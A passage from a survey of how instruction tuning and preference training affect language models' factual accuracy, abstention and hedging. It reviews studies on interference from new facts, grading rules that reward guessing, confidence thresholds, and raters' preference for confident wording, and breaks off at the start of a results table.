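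Margins in the tuned models also varied 3.9 times as much, so De Marez and colleagues repeated the comparison in units of each model's own spread. The gain in margin was then 1.10 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity to pressure was only 0.15 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Tuned models resisted pressure better mainly because they already favoured the right answer more strongly. The study covers only questions on which both models preferred the true answer. If tuning also widens the margin in favour of false answers, a tuned model could be harder to correct when it is wrong.

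### Training on facts the model does not have

SFT examples can contain facts that the base model never learned. Many researchers have suspected that such examples teach a model to make up facts, because they train it to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Ghosh and colleagues found that tuned models filled gaps in their knowledge with phrases from the training examples, which is consistent with this idea.

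In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the base model never gave the right answer when asked many times, using ten different sets of solved examples. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. These facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, but they did a great deal after 50 passes through the data. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

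A simple regression summarizes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, and accuracy is a percentage. Learning to reproduce known facts helped about as much as learning unknown ones hurt. But the experiment used only one model, and a fall in accuracy could mean either that the model had learned to make up facts or that it had lost access to old ones.

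Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated the cause using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places assigned to real countries. Some places had realistic names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. At 10,000 facts, names that mixed realistic pieces with code produced intermediate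 drops in accuracy. These results count against the idea that the model had learned to answer without support, since the names should then have made little difference. They also count against the idea that the network ran out of capacity, since the realistic and coded sets were the same size.

Their explanation treats the network as a memory that pairs a representation of each subject with an answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by

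learning rate × (effect of the new answer on y) × (overlap between the new and old subjects)

Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similarly the network represents the two names. A random code's representation overlaps less with Milan's, so the same training step raises that score less.

This is good evidence that interference, not a learned habit of guessing, causes most of the loss on known facts. The test questions all concerned facts the model had known, so the experiment can't show whether unfamiliar examples encourage the model to guess rather than abstain on other questions.

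Other experiments find damage to old facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly lowered performance on individuals from pretraining, and that mixing in old facts only partly helped. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as their university. When all the training facts about one attribute were new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people in the facts the model had already learned. The damage was smaller when the training data kept some already-learned facts about the same attribute. Training on new facts also reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Training on a few already-learned facts at the end restored much of that attention and accuracy.

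These are extreme cases of training on facts, and ordinary instruction data did less harm. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on a held-out set of facts first rose well above its initial 82.0%, then fell to 79.5%. The early rise suggests that training made existing knowledge easier to express. When they added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model, similar to the one in RLHF, accuracy ended at 85.2% and the model followed instructions at least as well. Interference might account for some of the loss in the Gemma 3 models, but Khalil and Mourad did not test for it.

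### Truths that answers do not use

A model can also answer wrongly while its internal state contains the relevant information. Laubrock showed this by asking models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true or false. The measure d' indicates how well the answers separate true statements from false ones. It is negative if the model favours "True" more for false statements than for true ones, and its maximum in this test is 4.54. Probes reached this maximum in all six base models.

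| Model | d' of answers, base | d' of answers, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Tuning greatly improved the answers of four models. The two Gemma base models seldom favoured either answer word, so their scores are less reliable. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time, but a biased threshold can't explain their low d', which depends only on how they rank the statements. A possible explanation comes from another probe, which Laubrock trained on statements without negation and applied to negated ones. It ranked them backwards in both base models, evidently because it had learned whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked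 the negated statements correctly.

Tuning made little difference to most models' answers about assorted facts without negation. For OLMo 2, d' was 1.79 before tuning and 1.84 after. The probe reached only 2.15 in the base model, so there was little unused information for tuning to bring out. An improvement on the negated statements is therefore not evidence that a model learned geography during tuning.

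Tuning can also change the representation itself, not only how the model reports it. Laubrock copied internal states from the SFT version of OLMo 2 into the base model while it processed the same prompt. At layer 12 of 32, copying only the states at the statement's words transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how the model represented a negated statement, in a form that the base model's later layers could already use. In Apertus, by contrast, most of the improvement appeared at the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

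But tuning made the same models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, lowering d' by 0.34 on average. The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge who had written a text.

He then tested the influence of training data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised d' from −0.30 to 4.28 on new texts of the same kind and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries. It lowered d' from 0.04 to −0.58 on short chat messages, because the features that identify AI-written news do not distinguish AI-written chat in the same way.

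## Abstention: whether tuned models decline when they do not know

When a tuned model is asked a question whose answer it never learned, it can make up an answer or abstain. An early, large comparison found that tuned models avoided fewer questions and made more errors than base models. However, it counted any output that gave no answer as avoidance, and much of that output from base models was unusable.

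### Less avoidance and more errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The tasks were to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions and transform texts, for example by shifting the times in an agenda. Only the city questions and some of the science questions depend mainly on factual recall.

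Each model received every question in 15 natural wordings, at zero temperature and without a system prompt. This produced about 4.2 million responses, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant by matching text patterns. Avoidant responses include admissions of ignorance (epistemic avoidance), refusals on ethical grounds and text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which Zhou and colleagues call non-conforming. If c, a and i are the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses, two measures follow:

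prudence = c + a

ultracrepidarianism = i / (a + i)

Prudence is the share of responses that are not wrong. Ultracrepidarianism, named after an old word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

The tuned models gave more correct answers than the base models, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest GPT base model, and text-davinci-003, a much larger model trained with RLHF. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. These models differ in size and other respects as well as in tuning, so the nine matched pairs in the LLaMA and BLOOM families allow a cleaner comparison. Tuned models in these families also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, although the change was milder in LLaMA. Larger base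 models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones.

A model that abstains when it doesn't know should avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by people's estimates of how likely they themselves were to fail each question. As difficulty rose, models gave fewer correct answers but seldom abstained more often. In a few models, including the last three in the GPT family, avoidance correlated weakly with difficulty on some tasks. Users therefore had no range of difficulty in which they could rely on a model either to be right or to abstain. In a separate study, people who checked the models' outputs also often accepted wrong answers, except on easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to verify.

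### Caution or unusable text

Off-task replies can make a base model look cautious. Zhou and colleagues report that the base models tended to give non-conforming output where the tuned models gave plausible wrong answers. The invented results below, for 100 questions, show how much such replies can affect ultracrepidarianism.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" | Off-task | i/(a+i), counting off-task text | i/(a+i), without off-task text |
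|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 30 | 2 | 48 | 38% | 94% |
| Tuned | 35 | 55 | 8 | 2 | 85% | 87% |

The tuned model looks far less cautious than the base model if off-task text counts as avoidance, but if that text is excluded, the tuned model is slightly more likely to answer that it does not know when it has no correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues found that some avoidance changed from non-conforming to epistemic in the tuned models. They call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. That drop matters for users, who can easily see that a list of unrelated questions is not an answer but may believe a wrong date. It doesn't settle whether tuning lowered the threshold, because it includes the loss of off-task text.

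*From Loops to Oops* (2024), by Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, also supports the view that base models were failing more visibly rather than abstaining. It describes repetition, degenerate text and made-up facts as "fallback behaviours" that appear when a model is uncertain. The researchers provoked these behaviours by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt, for example, begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Typically, a model gave its correct answers first, then made some up and finally repeated itself.

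Ivgi and colleagues found that larger models and those with more pretraining repeated fewer facts and made up more. Instruction-tuned models also repeated fewer and made up more than their base versions, especially in the OLMo and Llama 2 families. Base models did not abstain even when every possible answer was false. When Pythia models were asked about invented people, none abstained, and the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

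Asking for 25 items encourages errors, but the same trends appeared when the prompt gave no number. However, tuned models were also more likely to end a list early and so produced fewer facts. Prompts that told or showed models how to stop when they ran out of facts often worked for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but made little difference for Pythia and OLMo.

### Measuring useful and excessive abstention

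A fairer measure would separate abstentions that prevent errors from those that withhold correct answers. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) do this by comparing a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. Suppose training changes a model's answers to 100 questions as follows.

| After training | Right before (60) | Wrong before (34) | "I don't know" before (6) |
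|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 6 | 20 | 4 |

The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously right questions on which the model now abstains, here 6/60, or 10%. The prudence score considers only questions that the model got right neither before nor after training, and gives the share on which it now abstains. In the example, this is (20 + 4) / (5 + 1 + 20 + 4) = 24/30, or 80%. The honesty score combines the two:

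honesty = ½ [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)] = ½ (0.80 + 0.90) = 85%

"Prudence" has two meanings in this literature. Zhou and colleagues count right answers as well as abstentions, so the trained model above would have a prudence of 90% (60 right answers and 30 abstentions). The two scores can differ by much more. A model that answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly before and after training, and the other ten wrongly both times, scores 90% under Zhou's definition and 0% under Yang's.

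A model that never abstains and a model that always abstains both have an honesty score of 50%. To score higher, a model has to abstain more often on questions it would get wrong than on those it would get right, so abstaining more overall does not by itself raise the score.

All three of Yang's scores measure change from a starting model, so the same finished model can score differently depending on the starting point. A base model would be an awkward starting point because the scores have no category for off-task replies. Yang and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat 13B, which was already tuned. On questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, its prudence was 0%, meaning it never abstained on the questions it failed to answer correctly. A prompt that explicitly allowed it to decline raised prudence to 34% and over-conservativeness to 12.5%.

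Training worked better. Yang and colleagues sampled several responses to each of 8,000 questions, replaced the wrong ones with admissions of ignorance and fine-tuned the model on the result. Prudence rose to 68% and over-conservativeness to 16%, while accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. The model abstained on 86% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have known. Another version, trained on its own correct responses where it knew the answer and on reference answers where it did not, never abstained on either test.

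### What teaches a model to guess

The two versions differed mainly in the training responses to questions the model could not answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these responses determine what a model says when it doesn't know. A model can reduce its loss on a familiar training question by using a fact it has already learned. It has no such fact for an unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its average loss by learning what kind of response usually follows such questions. They predicted that the model would give the same kind of response to unfamiliar test questions.

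They tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they gave the base model some solved examples, sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three versions:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. It abstained more and more as familiarity fell.
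- The third saw equally many "I don't know" responses, but on randomly chosen questions. Its behaviour did not vary with familiarity in this way.

Simply adding examples of abstention can therefore make a model abstain more without helping it abstain on the right questions. A multiple-choice experiment showed that the effect isn't specific to abstention. When the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

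Rewards can have the same effect. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often if abstaining also scored −3, but abstained more often if it scored 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.6.

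These experiments examine what a model does when it has no fact to retrieve, a question the work on interference left open. Kang and colleagues used one small base model and labels designed for the purpose. Their results show that such examples can teach a model to guess, but do not show how much ordinary instruction data does so.

Pretraining also encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a base model whose probabilities match its training text must make up some facts even if that text contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the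 number of things seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen.

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would predict text poorly. Post-training doesn't have to preserve how well a model predicts text, so it could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages abstaining.

### Grading and the break-even confidence

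Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a very unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

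Grading by accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* gives OpenAI's results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors.

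Grading can shape a model directly when developers use the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. Experiments by Kang and colleagues show that such rewards can produce guessing. Grading can also shape a model indirectly if developers choose data, methods and model versions by their benchmark scores. This indirect effect is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with an argument about incentives, not a training experiment.

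They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. As in the memory experiment, answering with a penalty of k points is worthwhile when the probability p of being right is above k/(1 + k), which here equals t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. If the question states the penalty, a model can adjust its threshold to match.

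### Abstention in recent models

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tests four leading models from the second half of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows their results when the prompt stated no scoring rule, along with OpenAI's results for its two smaller models. For the four leading models, the shares of wrong and unattempted questions are calculated from their accuracy and their score with a 1-point penalty for errors, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

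| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | Ultracrepidarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 48% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 99% |

"Correct given attempted" is c/(c + i), the share of right answers among the questions a model tries to answer. It doesn't measure caution. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest value, mainly because it got the most questions right, even though it almost never abstained on the questions it didn't get right.

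Claude Opus 4.5 abstained much more than the other three leading models. When prompted never to abstain, it answered 46% of the questions correctly instead of 37%. Abstaining therefore lost it right answers on about 9% of the questions and prevented wrong ones on about 24%, assuming that the prompt did not otherwise change its answers. Its choice of when to abstain was useful but imperfect, since it could have correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it declined.

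These figures may not apply to the newer models released since. Developers don't publish base versions of the four leading models, so the table can't show what tuning changed. But all six models are tuned, and their abstention rates range from 1% to 52%, so it is hard to defend a general rule that tuned models don't abstain.

The 2026 study also shows how looking only at accuracy can lead developers to reject a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Accuracy fell for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. But with a 1-point penalty for errors, all four models' average scores rose, with Grok 4's going from 0.02 to 0.21.

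### Whether models follow a stated threshold

To follow a stated threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models do use such information. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and it got 63.7% right. They recorded the probability it gave to each option it chose as its confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. This confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy, was about 77%.

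Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B or is merely correlated with it. They identified a direction in the model's internal states that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they shifted the states towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they shifted them towards high confidence. The shifts worked mainly by changing the probabilities of the answers and the abstention option, and less by changing how the model used its confidence.

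A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still decide poorly. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 69.1%, only slightly higher than its original accuracy. Assuming its preferred answers stayed the same, as they did on 82% of the questions, it gave about 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Yet its original confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. Abstaining strictly by that confidence would have removed many more errors for the same number of abstentions. The prompt may partly explain the result, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

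The 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues tested whether the four leading models adjust to a stated rule. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved every model's score at a threshold of 0.5, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. But all four still answered too often at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where their scores were negative and they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

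GPT-4o abstained too often at low confidence thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage, and otherwise to choose an option to ask a better-informed model. Moon notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule should have answered every question. The option of getting help may have led GPT-4o to abstain more often.

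A prompt's wording can affect abstention more than the threshold does. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

Moon systematically tested how wording affects abstention in smaller open models. The main experiments used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken after SFT, after preference training and at the end of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without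 it.

The decisions were also inconsistent across thresholds. Without the extra line, models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version. A model that follows the rule and has a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would not do this.

Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain these failures. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased these two models' abstention by only about 3 points.

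Scores under the stated rule rose between SFT and preference training in all four model families, but they remained negative at a threshold of 0.75 for all 12 versions. Moon did not test the base models, so the results do not show whether SFT itself helped or hurt.

Another approach applies the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used graded answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and gave the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" prompt, the models answered only 7%. However, the conversion did not always transfer to other questions. Moon also fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects. There, at a threshold of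 0.75, the method did worse than abstaining on every question.

Training a model to follow thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it on others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds largely corrected this, but the model still relied on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, asking it to reply in a few words made it answer 93% of the questions.

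## Hedging and specificity: how models weaken the claims they make

A model can hedge a low-confidence claim, make it vaguer or leave it out. Ordinary tuning may change how often a model does each, and researchers have also designed tuning methods to teach these behaviors.

### One sentence, three ways to weaken it

Suppose a model writes "Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon in 1830". The place is right, but the year should be 1832. Suppose also that over many samples the model always answers Dijon, but gives 1830 half the time and other years in the 1830s the rest of the time.

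| Version | Truth of the date | What a reader learns about the date | Confidence expressed in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born in Dijon in 1830" | False | One year, which is wrong | Full |
| "born in Dijon, possibly in 1830" | Still the wrong year | One candidate year and a reason to check it | About half |
| "born in Dijon in the 1830s" | True | Ten possible years | Full |
| "born in Dijon" | No claim | Nothing | None |

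Adding "possibly" leaves the wrong year in the answer but shows readers how far to trust it, and the word suits a year that appears in half the samples. An answer that gives only the decade needs no hedge, because the decade is the same in all the samples.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) place vagueness and abstention on a single scale. They describe a claim by the set of possible situations in which it would be true. "In 1830" allows few situations, "in the 1830s" allows more, and abstaining allows them all. They prefer vaguer claims to hedges because it is unclear what probability a word like "likely" conveys.

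Truth alone does not determine how specific an answer should be. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. "The United States", "Honolulu" and the name of the hospital are all correct, so a grader that checks only truth would score them equally.

### What the measures can and cannot detect

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The program ignores a match if any of the three preceding tokens is "not" or another negation. The list was made for explanations of moral judgments and would work less well on biographies, where it would count "appeared in twelve films" as a hedge. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*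 (2024) reports that "just" and "like" are especially ambiguous, and that even its human coders mislabelled some hedges. Even a perfect count would not measure whether the hedges are warranted, because it would rise if a model added "possibly" to every sentence.

Another measure compares each hedge with the model's own consistency. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use the formula

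faithfulness = 1 − average of |D − C|

where C is the share of repeated samples that do not contradict the claim and D is the confidence that its wording conveys. D is about 0.5 for "possible" and close to 1 for "certain" or a plain statement. In the Eiffel example, C is 0.5 for the year 1830, so the plain statement scores about 0.5 and the version with "possibly" scores about 1. Eikema and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by C and average the scores of the bins, so that every level of confidence counts equally.

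A model that never hedges scores C in each bin, which averages 0.5. Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of any model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence, but the formula does not support this. If a model wrote "possibly" in every answer, the gap between D and C would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The model would score about 0.75 even though it hedged every answer the same way. A model that gives the same wrong year in every sample also gets the maximum score for calling it certain.

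Researchers often assess longer texts by splitting them into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and calculating the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The result depends on how they treat claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *It's All Training* (2026), which introduces a family of small models called Baguettotron, reports scores with and without these claims for descriptions of 500 Wikipedia subjects. The 600-million-parameter Baguettotron scored 79% and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 77% when the claims were excluded, but 42% and 30% when they were included in the total. A model can also raise its share of true claims by adding trivial ones, such as that Eiffel was a person.

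The number of claims shows how much a model commits to, but it falls whenever the model writes less. Shorter texts are also more likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a text of 20 claims has a 12% chance of being entirely correct, and a text of five claims has a 59% chance. A model could therefore produce many more error-free biographies by writing shorter ones, without getting better at recognizing its false claims.

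### How tuned models hedge

Tuned models in 2023 rarely hedged unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave MMLU questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and searched the answers for 105 expressions of uncertainty and 76 of certainty. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any of them. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, an average of 20% of answers contained expressions of certainty and 14% contained expressions of uncertainty. These expressions were somewhat informative, but only 53% of the answers marked as certain were right, compared with 32% of those marked as uncertain, which is far too low to justify phrases like "I'm confident".

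In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and language models advised quiz-takers and tried to persuade them. The people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. This result may not apply to ordinary questions, because trying to persuade someone gives an adviser a reason to sound sure.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 tuned models and 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To measure the model's confidence in a sentence, they drew more responses to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then gave each hedge a value for that model by averaging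 its confidence across the sentences containing the hedge. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its "probably" would have a value of 0.7.

Different hedges had similar values. Their standard deviation within a dataset was, on average, between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The values also shifted between datasets. For GPT-5, the average value of a hedge differed from the confidence of new sentences containing it by 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one.

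For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. Without that marker, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. The presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice of hedge for most of these models.

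None of these results shows what tuning changed, because all the models were already tuned. Few studies directly count hedges or claims in matched pairs of base and tuned models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues come closest, having examined base models, instruction-tuned models and reward models and identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfident wording. On claim counts, Ivgi and colleagues found that tuned models tend to end lists of facts early. Liu and Cohan leave open how SFT and RLHF separately affect hedging.

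### Raters who prefer confident answers

Preference training could discourage hedging if the people who compare answers dislike it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a bias against uncertain language in the human preference datasets that developers use for training.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how assertiveness affects people's ratings of model responses. They used hidden instructions to make models respond either cautiously or with authority, then had separate groups of people rate the responses' quality, errors and assertiveness. More assertive responses received higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68). The researchers acknowledge that this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

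The raters' judgments of factual errors are stronger evidence of bias. The three researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves and found that the raters missed more factual errors in assertive responses. The raters also thought that cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who rewarded a model based on these ratings would therefore penalize a form of caution that reduced errors. However, the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

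Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The models differed in many other ways, so comparing Llama 2 before and after RLHF would be a better test.

People act on confident wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty or was stated plainly, and about 10% of the time when it opened with an expression of uncertainty. A model that drops its hedges therefore expresses confidence, even if it never writes "I'm certain". In a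 longer game with feedback, the AI system gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Participants' scores stayed lower in later rounds, even though the hedges had become reliable.

Preference training may not be the only reason models misuse expressions of certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes an earlier proposal that models also learn this from internet forums, where questions are phrased confidently and answers often contain hedges. If this is right, base models already have the problem.

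### Removing or flagging unfamiliar claims

SFT data can teach a model to write detailed answers that go beyond its knowledge. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this by editing the data to suit the model. Their method, UNIT, first splits each training answer into atomic claims and estimates how familiar each claim is to the base model. For each token in a claim, the program calculates

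probability of tokens with the same meaning / probability of tokens with the same or a contradictory meaning

Suppose the training answer gives Eiffel's birth year as 1832, and the base model assigns 0.45 to 1832, 0.45 to other years and 0.10 to words that are not years. The ratio is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5, because the program leaves out words that would begin a different kind of claim. It multiplies the ratios for all the tokens in a claim and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. The most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset count as unfamiliar.

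In one version, UNIT-cut, another language model rewrites each training answer without its unfamiliar claims. Wu and colleagues ran SFT on two base models with the original and edited versions of LFRQA, which contains long answers to questions in seven fields, and LIMA, a smaller general set. They then had the tuned models write 500 biographies. GPT-4o judged whether each biography was more informative than one from a reference model, ignoring whether the claims were true. The informativeness score is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

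| Base model and training data | True claims, original → edited data | Informativeness, original → edited data |
|---|---|---|
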